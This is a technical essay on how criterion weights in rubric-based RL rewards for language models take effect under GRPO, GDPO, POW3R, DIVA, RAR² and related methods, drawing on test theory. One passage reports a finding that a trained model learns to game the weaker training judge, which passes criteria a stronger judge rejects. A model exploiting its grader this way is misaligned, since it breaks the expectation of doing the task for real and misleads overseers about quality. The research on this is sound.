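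The number of runs depends on how much the results vary. *What Broke & Why* (2026) works through the standard calculation. When repeated runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per condition, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. The number grows with the square of the ratio between the standard deviation and the gain:

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

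The nine RLOO runs suggest a standard deviation of about 0.9 points for value-weighted accuracy. Detecting RLEV's 1.5-point advantage over shuffled values would then take about six runs per condition, or 24 in all. If half of that advantage came from difficulty, detecting the remaining 0.75 points would take about 23 runs per condition. That many runs would be expensive with a 7B model, but a smaller model might be enough for a first test. The exam questions and their marks are already public.

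## How weights work inside a grading rubric

RLEV's judge marked each answer as a whole right or wrong. With a rubric, the judge marks several criteria, and the weighted sum of these marks ranks the rollouts for one question. The formula for the variance of a weighted test score therefore applies directly.

### Where the weights come from

Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations. Few training sets have expert rubrics like these, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics from reference answers. GPT-4o wrote them for 20,166 medical questions, with an average of seven or eight criteria per question, and gave each criterion a number and one of four labels. The experiments used only the labels, and Gunjal and colleagues chose a weight for each label by hand.

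| Label | Share of criteria | Weight | Share of all the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 31% | 1.0 | 42% |
| Important | 34% | 0.7 | 33% |
| Pitfall (points for avoiding it) | 13% | 0.9 | 16% |
| Optional | 22% | 0.3 | 9% |

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria, and recommending the safe dose is one of two essential ones. An answer that gets only the dose wrong still earns 81% of the available weight. Whether training encourages that answer depends on how the other rollouts score.

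### An essential criterion that most rollouts meet

Suppose a model answers a question about a drug 16 times, the number of rollouts that Gunjal and colleagues used. The essential criterion, stating the safe dose, has a weight of 3, and 15 rollouts meet it. Three optional criteria, such as describing side effects, have a weight of 1 each, and half the rollouts meet each of them. If the criteria are uncorrelated, their contributions to the variance of the scores are

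$$3^2 \times \tfrac{15}{16} \times \tfrac{1}{16} = 0.53 \qquad\qquad 3 \times 1^2 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.75$$

The essential criterion has half the nominal weight but only 41% of the effective weight. (In a single group of 16, these correlations can't be exactly zero, but they average out over many groups.)

The rollout that misses the safe dose can score at most 3 points, the minimum for the other 15, so it comes last or ties for last, as the designer would want. But the other 15 all meet the essential criterion, so only the optional criteria rank them. Under GRPO, a rollout that states the safe dose but meets none of the optional criteria has an advantage of −1.16, so training makes that answer less likely even though it is safe.

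If all 16 rollouts state the safe dose, the criterion contributes nothing to the ranking, whether its weight is 3 or 300.

The pull on the update is even more lopsided. The rearrangement that gave v · p(1 − p) for a whole question also works for each criterion separately. With pass rate pⱼ on criterion j, and Dⱼ the direction that makes meeting it more probable, the average update before any normalisation is

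$$g = \sum_j w_j\,p_j(1-p_j)\,D_j$$

The coefficient of D is 0.18 for the essential criterion and 0.25 for each optional one, even though the essential criterion has three times the weight of an optional one. The directions may differ in length, however.

GRPO cancels question weights but preserves the ratios between criterion weights. It divides the whole sum by one standard deviation, which scales every criterion in the group by the same factor.

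### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward within the group before adding them up, much as Oosterhof advised teachers to do with exam scores:

$$A_i = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{r_{ij} - \operatorname{mean}(r_j)}{\operatorname{std}(r_j)}$$

Designers have to apply the weights after the first normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them. A final normalisation over the batch then keeps the advantages from growing as designers add rewards.

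The GDPO paper's main argument for its method is that GRPO loses information. Suppose two rollouts are scored on two right-or-wrong rewards, and the first earns neither. GRPO gives the second rollout an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both, while GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both.

The method also changes the effective weights. In the drug example, each criterion's variance becomes the square of its weight, so the essential criterion's share of the variance rises from 41% to 75%. The coefficient of D becomes wⱼ√(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)), which is 0.73 for the essential criterion and 0.50 for each optional one. That ratio of 1.5 to 1 is closer than before to the intended 3 to 1, but still well short of it.

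Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on models that call software tools. One reward, 0 or 1, was for correct output format. The other, from −3 to 3, was for correct tool calls. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. The gains were smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

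GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy, and the model never produced the correct format. A likely reason is that rewards differ by at most 1 when rollouts differ only in format, but by up to 6 when they differ in correctness. Dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges the small differences, and without it the groups that differ in correctness dominate the batch.

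On maths problems, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO scored 29.4% on the AIME 2024 competition, 6.3 percentage points higher than with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO did not make it more accurate, but the share of overlong answers fell from 91.5% to 6.5%.

### When lower weights fail to loosen a length limit

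Both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while accuracy dropped. Liu and colleagues tried to put accuracy first by lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25. They also tested a conditional length reward, which a rollout earns only if its answer is correct. Each cell below gives a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024, then the share of its answers that were too long. Before training, the model's accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers were too long.

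| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

With the ordinary reward, halving the weight hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit. Liu and colleagues conclude that stated weights fail when one objective is much easier than another, because the model maximises the easy one whatever the weights. They point out that the share of overlong answers sometimes fell as the weight fell. This is probably noise, since with 16 answers to each of 30 problems, 1.5% is about seven answers and 0.8% about four.

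The weights had some effect. GRPO's accuracy rose by 3.1 points as the length weight fell, roughly as the designer wanted, but was still lower than before training.

The weight has little effect under GRPO partly because GRPO normalises rewards after weighting them. On a hard problem, all 16 answers may be wrong. Length is then the only reward that varies, and its weight cancels just as a question weight does, so a weight of 0.25 pushes the model towards short wrong answers as strongly as a weight of 1. GDPO avoids this by applying the weight after normalising, yet it was almost as insensitive to the weight. The length limit is easy enough that even a small reward eventually brings nearly every answer under it, which leaves little variance for the weight to act on.

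The conditional reward removes the incentive for short wrong answers. With c for correctness and l for staying within the limit, the total reward changes from c + wl to

$$c + w\,c\,l = c\,(1 + w\,l)$$

At a weight of 1, the ordinary reward gives a short wrong answer the same score as a long correct one. The conditional reward gives the short wrong answer 0 and the long correct one 1. With the conditional reward, GDPO was more accurate than the untrained model at every weight, and under both methods more answers ran long each time the weight was lowered.

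Making a reward conditional also changes the goal, since brevity now has no value in a wrong answer. This suits a maths problem, but it would suit a medical rubric less well if the easy criterion were a warning that matters even if the diagnosis is wrong.

Liu and colleagues found a similar advantage for GDPO in programming. They rewarded models for passing tests, avoiding crashes and keeping correct answers short. Models trained with GDPO passed about as many tests as those trained with GRPO but produced fewer crashes and fewer overlong answers on all four benchmarks.

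### When a rare penalty gets a full share

Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026, *OCRia-1 Technical Report*) addressed the same problem but rejected this solution. Their model transcribes document pages, and its reward has 34 terms. Most score the quality of tables, charts and formatting, but 12 are penalties that stay at zero unless the output contains a particular error, such as two tables merged into one. The researchers warn that under fixed weights, the terms whose scores differ most between rollouts can dominate the rest. But they avoided normalising each term separately because it can give penalties as much influence as the quality terms they are supposed to protect.

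Suppose a quality score has a standard deviation of 0.1 across 16 rollouts, and one of them receives a penalty of 0.1. If the score and the penalty are uncorrelated, the penalty accounts for about 5% of the variance in the total. Normalising the two separately and weighting them equally raises that share to half. The penalty then lowers that rollout's advantage by 3.9, as much as if its quality were nearly four standard deviations below average.

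A smaller weight after normalisation would reduce the penalty for an error, but the penalty would still depend on how common the error is. If a fraction p of rollouts make the error, the normalised gap between rollouts with and without it is 1/√(p(1 − p)). This gap shrinks from 4.1 when one rollout in 16 makes the error to 2 when half do.

Liu and colleagues combined two or three rewards, each a goal in its own right, and normalising them made the stated weights more meaningful. In OCRia-1, by contrast, a penalty has a small spread because the error is rare, and the designers did not want to enlarge that spread. Instead of normalising, they adjust the weights during training according to each term's variance. OCRia-1 scored higher than every system they compared it with, but Rangapur and colleagues attribute this mainly to its training data, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the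 weighting works.

### Whether different weights train different models

Three sets of experiments changed the weights and held the rest of the training fixed, and the trained models differed little each time. Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their criteria. The model trained without labels scored 38.8% on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, and the model trained with them scored 37.2%. The researchers used labels either as multipliers in a weighted sum or as guidance for a judge that gives one overall rating, so this result is direct evidence about numerical weights only if the test used the sum.

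In *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes its own rubric before it answers. The criteria are either hard rules, such as a required format, or general principles, such as completeness. Giving hard rules twice the weight of principles produced an average score of 45.2% on two instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 44.6% for equal weights. On one of the benchmarks, IFBench, the difference was one prompt out of 294.

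In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models to use software tools safely. Their rubric scores the choice of tools, the arguments passed to them, the final response and helpfulness. They compared weights that a language model wrote for each task with weights fixed in advance for each type of task. The fixed weights did slightly better on safety and about the same on usefulness. Neither version used equal weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether weighting helps.

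All three papers also removed part of the reward, which usually had a larger effect.

| Paper | Effect of changing the weights | Effect of removing part of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | +1.6 points without labels | −2.3 points with essential criteria only |
| *Think-with-Rubrics* | −0.6 points with equal weights | −4.5 points on open-ended tasks without the reward for writing enough criteria |
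| Loye and colleagues | Safety differed by 0.1 to 3.0 points across three models | Safety fell by 12.0 points without response safety |

The removals in RUBAS also show that a nominal weight is a poor guide to influence. On harmful tasks, which made up 85% of the training data, the choice of tools had 50% of the weight and the arguments had 8%. Removing the score for tool choice lowered the safety score by 5.7 points, while removing the score for arguments raised it by 6.2 points and lowered usefulness by 3.8. Loye and colleagues report one result per condition, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but their order does not match the order of the weights.

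Test theory predicts that weights like these have little effect on scores. The label weights of Gunjal and colleagues have a spread, c, of 0.36, and the weights in a rubric with equal numbers of hard rules and principles have a spread of 0.33. For a rubric of eight criteria that correlate at 0.1 with each other, either spread gives a correlation of about 0.97 between the weighted and unweighted scores. Weights matter more when there are fewer items, and a rubric is much shorter than the typical exam, but these weights vary little enough that their effect is still small.

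In training, it also matters whether a rollout lands above or below the group average. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the proportion of rollouts that change sides is

$$\frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

At a correlation of 0.97, 8% of rollouts change sides, or about one in a group of 16. If one criterion instead had ten times the weight of each of the other seven, the correlation would fall to 0.70 and a quarter of the rollouts would change sides. None of the three experiments used weights this uneven.

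### Minor criteria that outweigh a correct answer

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposing case with an example of two answers to a question about the capital of France. One correctly names Paris. The other names the wrong city but scores higher under equal weights because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

Their method asks a language model which of two criteria is more important, for every pair and in both orders. If both replies favour criterion i over criterion j, a table records a fixed ratio α for the pair, and otherwise it records 1. The weights are the solution of

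$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,w_j = \lambda\,w_i$$

with the largest possible λ, where aᵢⱼ is the recorded ratio. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model makes them again with its earlier reasons in view.

For one essential criterion and k equally minor ones, the weights are in the ratio α to 1. With α = 3, naming Paris gets a weight of 0.6 and the heading and closing get 0.2 each, so the correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4. But the essential criterion outweighs all the minor ones together only if α is greater than k, so with four minor criteria the wrong answer could win again. The label weights of Gunjal and colleagues have the same limit, since two important criteria or four optional ones outweigh an essential one. A condition like the one Liu and colleagues put on length would remove this limit, because a wrong answer would then earn nothing for meeting minor criteria, however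 many there were.

Yang and colleagues first tested how often the weighted scores agree with known preferences between two answers. On six benchmarks, their weights raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points over equal weights, with an average gain of 2.6. The four-label scheme gained 1.5 points on average, so its weights seem to carry some information about quality.

Some of the improvement may come from breaking ties, which count as half right. With eight uncorrelated criteria and a 50% chance of an answer meeting each one, two answers meet the same number about 20% of the time. Weights that broke all these ties and chose the better answer in two thirds of them would raise accuracy by 3.3 points without reversing any other ranking. Breaking ties would still be useful in training, where tied rollouts get identical advantages.

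They then trained three models with GRPO. The table shows how often a judge preferred each model's answers to a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, after adjusting for length. The third column of results comes from a method that gives less weight to correlated criteria and ignores importance.

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Less weight for correlated criteria | Importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
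| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 20.4% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 45.8% | 46.4% |

Yang and colleagues report five measures for each of three models, and importance weights beat equal weights in all 15 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 points. This is the best evidence so far that criterion weights can change a trained model. But it comes from only three pairs of training runs, and if the weights made no difference, importance weights would still do better in all three pairs one time in eight.

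Reducing the weight of correlated criteria gained 1.3 points on average, so overlap between criteria probably explains some of the problem with equal weights. In an example from Yang and colleagues, three criteria reward the same recommendation, so an answer that makes it beats a more informative one. Tests double count in the same way when a total includes both reading and vocabulary scores. Double counting is easier to miss in a rubric, because a language model may write the same requirement three times in different words, and nobody checks the correlations for each of 20,000 questions.

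### Criteria that work against each other

As with McClelland's trade-offs, importance weights should matter most when criteria conflict. A longer answer, for example, can include more of what a rubric requires but has more chances to include something it shouldn't. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics from a data set in which 90% of the criteria require something to be present and 9% require something to be absent. After training, the model met more criteria of the first kind (35%, up from 20%) but fewer of the second (37%, down from 40%), and its answers were nearly four times as long.

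They then had a language model raise the weights of the criteria that require something to be absent. The answers became 1% shorter, but the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 25.5% to 24.2%, so the change did not help. These criteria are so few that, if all the weights started equal, even tripling theirs would give them only about 22% of the total. Each one also covers a particular mistake, and an answer can avoid all of those mistakes and still be padded.

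Adding two general criteria, that every part of the answer is necessary and that every claim is correct, raised the share to only 27.6%. One possible reason is that long answers almost always fail such strict criteria, so scores on them would vary little.

What worked was to measure the share of good sentences directly and change how it enters the reward. With P for that share and R for the weighted share of criteria met, the reward became

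$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This is close to zero if either part is, so meeting more criteria can't make up for padding. The share of good sentences rose to 53.2%, and the answers were 62% shorter than with the ordinary rubric reward. The weighted share of criteria met fell only from 35.7% to 32.5%. A judge that did not see the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 68% of the time, compared with 3% under the ordinary reward.

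## Weighting criteria by importance or by how well they measure

In the rubrics described above, people or language models mostly set the weights by judging what matters. Several methods from 2026 instead set or adjust weights according to how well each criterion separates the current rollouts. Test researchers considered a similar approach, giving more weight to more reliable components, but Stanley and Wang showed that this can make a test less valid.

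### A more reliable total that predicts less

In one of Stanley and Wang's examples, two components have reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.95. They correlate at 0.40 and 0.20 with the outcome that the test should predict, and at 0.10 with each other. Suppose they are a role play with a patient and a long multiple-choice paper, and the outcome is later performance at work. If both scores are standardised and their errors are independent, weights of w₁ and w₂ give

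$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \frac{0.50\,w_1^2 + 0.05\,w_2^2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 0.2\,w_1w_2} \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{0.40\,w_1 + 0.20\,w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 0.2\,w_1w_2}}$$

| Weights (role play, paper) | Reliability | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.405 |
| 0.01 and 1, the most reliable total | 0.95 | 0.204 |
| 2.4 and 1, the most valid total | 0.60 | 0.431 |

Choosing weights to make the total as reliable as possible leaves the role play with almost no weight, which halves the validity. The total is most valid when the role play has more than twice the weight of the paper, even though half the variation in role-play scores is error.

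The conflict arises because the components measure different things. They correlate at only 0.15, even after allowing for measurement error. If both measured a single quality, and only that quality predicted performance at work, the most reliable total would also be the most valid. Whether designers can safely weight criteria by how well they measure therefore depends largely on whether the criteria share one underlying quality.

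### Weights that follow the current rollouts

In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) start from human weights and adjust them during training. They first sampled answers from two models to 1,300 prompts. About half the criteria got the same verdict on every answer, and so did about half of those with the highest human weights. Human weights were essentially uncorrelated with the variance of the verdicts.

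Their method, POW3R, uses each criterion's human weight, its verdicts and its category, such as truthfulness or style. After each pass through the data, it calculates a target for the factor that multiplies the human weight:

$$\hat\alpha_j = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{s_j}{\bar s}$$

Here sⱼ is the standard deviation of the verdicts on criterion j, and s̄ is the weighted average of these standard deviations in that criterion's category. POW3R keeps the factor between 0.67 and 1.5 and moves it one fifth of the way toward its target at each update. Every category keeps an equal share of the total reward.

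Tyagi and colleagues trained three models on rubrics for questions about images and three on HealthBench. POW3R had the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons. Its rubric scores averaged 2.2 points higher than those from fixed human weights. Giving the categories equal shares accounted for 1.0 of those points, and the adjustment itself added about 1.2. Each score is an average over three runs, though the main tables don't show how much the runs varied.

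It is not obvious why such an adjustment should help. In the run that Tyagi and colleagues analysed most closely, the factors within a category had a standard deviation of only 0.06 to 0.09. With eight criteria that correlate at 0.1, such slightly uneven weights give scores that correlate at 0.998 with unweighted scores. Only about 2% of rollouts would cross the group average.

Tyagi and colleagues point out that POW3R shifts weight away from criteria with unanimous verdicts, which widens the spread of the rewards by 25% to 37%. But because GRPO divides by that spread, taking weight from a unanimous criterion leaves the advantages unchanged if the rubric has only one category. With several categories, it can change them, because the other criteria in the same category gain influence relative to those in other categories.

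Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Work*, use a simpler rule called DIVA. It takes the judge's graded scores on a checklist and weights each item by the variance of its scores across the answers, plus a small constant:

$$w_j = V_j + \varepsilon$$

DIVA does not use human weights. Cook and colleagues report an 11.8% improvement in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Qwen3-8B. In a comparison by Yazdani and colleagues, a model trained with DIVA earned 73.1% of the available rubric points, compared with 73.8% under fixed points and 74.7% under POW3R. These scores are calculated with the human points that DIVA does not use. Each figure comes from one training run, so the small deficit may be due to chance.

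DIVA counts variance twice. When verdicts are right-or-wrong, a criterion's influence on the update is already proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of rollouts that meet it, and DIVA multiplies it by p(1 − p) again. Under equal weights, a criterion that 15 of 16 rollouts meet has 23% as much influence as one that half of them meet, and DIVA reduces this to 5%.

The AllSpark Team's *CompoWorld* (2026) favours criteria that the model often fails. It trains agents on tasks that span several services, such as looking up overdue tickets in a database and then emailing the customers. The weight depends only on the pass rate in the group and a positive constant λ:

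$$w_j = \lambda + (1 - p_j)$$

Ignoring human weights makes more sense here, because a task succeeds only if the agent meets every criterion. When λ is small, a criterion's pull is close to p(1 − p)², the factor that Power 2 uses for whole questions. A criterion that every rollout fails has the largest weight but can't distinguish between rollouts. The trained model gained 9.17 points on average across eight benchmarks, but it also had new training environments and supervised examples, so the gain is weak evidence that the weights helped.

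*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each of the designer's weights by roughly the square of the room left for improvement on that criterion. This method beat the best fixed weighting by 1.38 to 2.50 points on average, depending on the model.

All these methods depend on the judge's verdicts, and a criterion on which the judge scores rollouts differently may not separate good answers from bad ones. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with two judges in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers to different medical questions. Late in training, the model scored 27.0% with POW3R and 28.2% with fixed weights. With POW3R, GPT-4o-mini also passed more criteria that Claude rejected, 42.2% compared with 40.4% with fixed weights.

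The result comes from one run per method, but it is notable because two of POW3R's designers are among the authors. They suggest that POW3R may put the most pressure on the criteria the model is learning to game. Tyagi and colleagues could have missed this effect because they trained with GPT-5.4-nano and evaluated with the closely related GPT-5.4-mini.

### Estimating one quality from the pattern of verdicts

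Yazdani and colleagues' method, Rubric Response Theory, doesn't add up points. It treats the verdicts as evidence about a rollout's overall quality, z, and uses the estimate of z as the reward. A small network reads the prompt and each criterion, then predicts the criterion's difficulty bⱼ and discrimination aⱼ. The chance that a rollout of quality z meets the criterion is

$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

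where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same S-shape as the logistic curve in Birnbaum's model. With cⱼ equal to 1 for a criterion met and 0 for one missed, the reward is the value of z that maximises

$$\sum_j \Big[c_j \log P_j(z) + (1-c_j)\log\big(1-P_j(z)\big)\Big] - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The last term pulls the estimate towards an average quality of zero, which prevents a perfect set of verdicts from producing an infinite reward.

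Suppose a rubric has an easy, a medium and a hard criterion, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and that σ and every discrimination equal 1.

| Criteria met | Points under equal weights | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and medium | 2 | 0.34 |
| Medium and hard | 2 | 0.25 |
| Hard only | 1 | −0.25 |
| Easy only | 1 | −0.34 |

A good rollout rarely misses an easy criterion, so missing one lowers the estimate more than meeting the hard one raises it. Among weak rollouts, meeting the hard criterion is more surprising than missing an easy one, so it counts for more. The estimate therefore breaks ties between rollouts with equal points.

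Yazdani and colleagues also prove when a fixed set of points captures as much information about quality as possible. If the verdicts are independent once quality is fixed, the sensitivity of a weighted sum to a small change in quality, relative to its noise, is

$$\text{SNR}(z) = \frac{\big(\sum_j w_j P_j'(z)\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2\,P_j(z)\big(1-P_j(z)\big)}$$

where P′ is the slope of the curve. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this ratio is largest when

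$$w_j \;\propto\; \frac{P_j'(z)}{P_j(z)\big(1-P_j(z)\big)} = \frac{a_j\,\phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)}{P_j(z)\big(1-P_j(z)\big)}$$

with φ the normal density. These weights change with z. Once two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of points is best at every level of quality.

The theorem depends on the choice of curve. For a logistic curve, the slope is aⱼPⱼ(1 − Pⱼ), so the best weight is aⱼ at every quality, as Birnbaum found. After rescaling, the normal and logistic curves differ by less than 0.01 in probability, so fixed weights need not lose much information. In the earlier drug example, 15 of 16 rollouts stated the safe dose (weight 3), and half met each of three optional criteria (weight 1). If all four criteria discriminate equally, equal weights capture 99% of the available information at the group's typical quality. The designer's weights capture 89%, because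 they emphasise the safe dose for reasons other than measurement.

With Qwen3.5-4B and four sets of rubrics, the method raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over fixed points and by 0.8 over POW3R. The gains were the same when Yazdani and colleagues scored the answers with human-assigned points, which the method never uses. But they trained each model only once, and their confidence intervals cover variation between prompts, not between training runs. With two other base models, the method differed from fixed points by −0.2 and +0.1 percentage points.

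The evidence that discrimination matters is also weak. In one test, the method predicted each left-out verdict from the rollout's other verdicts. It gave a met criterion a higher probability than a missed one 79.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% when every discrimination was set to 1. In a separate comparison, letting discrimination vary improved a similar measure by 0.7 points.

### Repeated judgments and unstable criteria

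Suppose half the rollouts pass each of two criteria. The judge always repeats its verdict when it regrades an answer on the first criterion, but its verdicts on the second are effectively random. The verdicts on both criteria have a variance of 0.25, so a method that uses only variance would give them the same weight.

*RAR²* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan Team and three universities, separates the two cases by having the judge assess each answer several times. If q is the probability that the judge passes a given answer, the variance of a single verdict splits into two parts:

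$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{verdict}) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(q)}_{\text{differences between answers}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[q(1-q)\big]}_{\text{judge noise}}$$

Averaging K verdicts divides the noise by K. The reliability of the average is

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\varphi}{1 + (K-1)\varphi}$$

where φ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer. Testers use this equation, the Spearman–Brown formula, to predict how much a longer test would improve reliability. With five verdicts per answer, half the variance reflects real differences once φ reaches 1/6.

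A group of 16 answers gives only a rough estimate of a criterion's reliability, φ, so *RAR²* uses a statistical model to calculate the probability that φ is at least one half. If that probability is too low, the method drops the criterion from the reward for that group. The remaining criteria keep their importance weights in the same proportions.

The table gives average scores on five test sets covering medicine, finance, law and other professional work, with three training runs per method.

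| Model | Fixed weights | POW3R | RAR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.6% | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.9% | 45.6% | 47.5% |

The gains over fixed weights were 3.1 and 3.7 points. The fixed-weight models also trained on repeated verdicts, so averaging out some of the judge's noise can't alone explain the gains. On individual test sets, the gains ranged from 2.1 to 4.8 points, while the standard deviations between runs were below 0.9 for both methods. The final tests used every criterion, including those the method had dropped during training. These results are stronger evidence than the single runs of Rubric Response Theory.

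Unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signals on HealthBench, even though physicians had written the rubrics and the judge ran at its highest reasoning setting.

Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. When the judge always chose its most probable next word, its verdicts became more consistent, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%. Dropping a criterion because the judge applies it inconsistently is also risky, because that criterion may be the only one that covers something important, like the role play in Stanley and Wang's example.

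### Duties that don't indicate a common quality

Yazdani and colleagues assumed that all the criteria in a rubric indicate one quality. To test this, they measured how much of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts their estimate of that quality explained. It explained 73% to 85%, and the remaining dependence was concentrated among criteria with similar wording.

But this check can't show that the model handles a rarely broken rule properly. If nearly every rollout obeys a rule, the verdicts on that rule hardly vary, so they add almost nothing to the dependence the model is meant to explain. The model could fit well overall even if breaking the rule had no connection with the quality it estimates.

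A pharmacist has to supply the right dose, check for allergies and keep patients' records private. One who gets every dose right but never checks for allergies has neglected a duty, and accuracy elsewhere doesn't make up for it. These duties define good work rather than merely indicating a general ability. If the privacy rule has a discrimination of 0.2, the other criteria have 1, and the pass rates are as in the drug example, the formula for the best weights gives the rule about a quarter of the weight of an ordinary criterion, although the designer may have wanted it to have three times as much.

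The choice of method strongly affects such a rule, as the drug example shows. The table assumes that verdicts are uncorrelated, that λ is 0.5 for CompoWorld, that all the criteria are in one POW3R category, and that POW3R's factors have reached their targets. For Rubric Response Theory, the table uses the weights that are best when all criteria discriminate equally.

| Weighting | Safe dose: share of weight | Safe dose: share of score variance |
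|---|---|---|
| Designer's weights | 50% | 41% |
| POW3R | 41% | 26% |
| Rubric Response Theory | 30% | 12% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 7% |
| CompoWorld | 16% | 2% |
| DIVA | 7% | 0.4% |

GDPO moves the variance share in the opposite direction, to 75%.

POW3R offers some protection because no criterion can lose more than a third of its human weight before the category is rescaled. A designer could also put the safe dose in its own category, which would keep its weight and variance shares at 50% and 41%. CompoWorld's λ keeps every weight positive, but it treats a safety rule like any other criterion. DIVA's only protection is its small constant.

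Rubric Response Theory does not use a designer's points, and its way of saving money could make that problem worse. It can have the judge check only the most informative criteria. Checking half of them kept the share of criteria met within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full judging. But at equal discrimination, a rule that 99% of rollouts obey provides about one ninth as much information as a criterion that half of them meet. The judge would usually check such a rule last, and with a limited budget it might not check it at all, so a violation could go unpunished.

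RAR² has the most explicit safeguard. Its designers can exempt a criterion from removal for normative reasons, and the method also keeps any criterion for which it has too little evidence. If one rollout in 16 clearly gives a dangerous dose, the judge's verdicts will be consistent and the criterion will normally keep its full weight. For rules that the judge assesses inconsistently, someone still has to list the exemptions in advance.

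*RuACT* (2026) addresses criteria that every rollout meets. A language model splits such a criterion into finer ones without seeing the answers. For example, "states the safe dose" might become "gives the maximum per day" and "says how long to wait between doses". The method keeps up to three finer criteria that some rollouts meet and others miss. These share the original criterion's weight, so an important topic can still influence training. But the finer criteria may be less important than the original, and the method doesn't reduce their combined weight to match.

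A designer can also take a duty out of the weighted sum and enforce it as a hard rule. Huang and colleagues tested a reward called Veto, which applies hard rules before scoring other qualities. Averaged over six benchmarks, it scored 3.3 to 4.3 points lower than equal weights, depending on the model. Those benchmarks mostly measure general quality, so the comparison shows how much the hard rules lowered it but not how many violations they prevented.

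## Ways to make the realised weight match the intended one

A designer who keeps a weighted sum can still correct its weights. Test makers do this either by solving for the nominal weights that give each part of an exam its intended share of the variance, or by writing more items about whatever matters most.

### Solving for the nominal weights

Wilks, and later Dunnette and Hoggatt, chose the contributions first and worked back to the weights. Take the multiple-choice paper with a standard deviation of 15 and the essay with one of 5, which correlate at 0.5. The examiner wants the paper to count twice as much as the essay. If the standardised scores have weights of x and 1, their contributions are x² + 0.5x and 1 + 0.5x, so x has to satisfy

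$$x^2 + 0.5x = 2\,(1 + 0.5x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 1.69$$

Weights of 2 and 1 gave the multiple-choice paper 71% of the variance, and weights of 1.69 and 1 give it two thirds. To apply the second pair to raw marks, the examiner divides each weight by the standard deviation of the marks it applies to, which gives 0.112 for a multiple-choice mark and 0.2 for an essay mark. Each essay mark should therefore count 1.78 times as much as a multiple-choice mark.

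With more components, a computer can find the positive weights that minimise

$$\tfrac12 \sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j \sigma_{ij} - \sum_i t_i \ln w_i$$

where tᵢ is the target for component i and σᵢᵢ is its variance. At the minimum, the slope in every wᵢ is zero, and multiplying that slope by wᵢ shows that each contribution kᵢ equals its target. The function has a single minimum unless one component is an exact combination of the others. For the reading, vocabulary and drawing tests, equal contributions require standardised weights of 1, 1 and 1.25.

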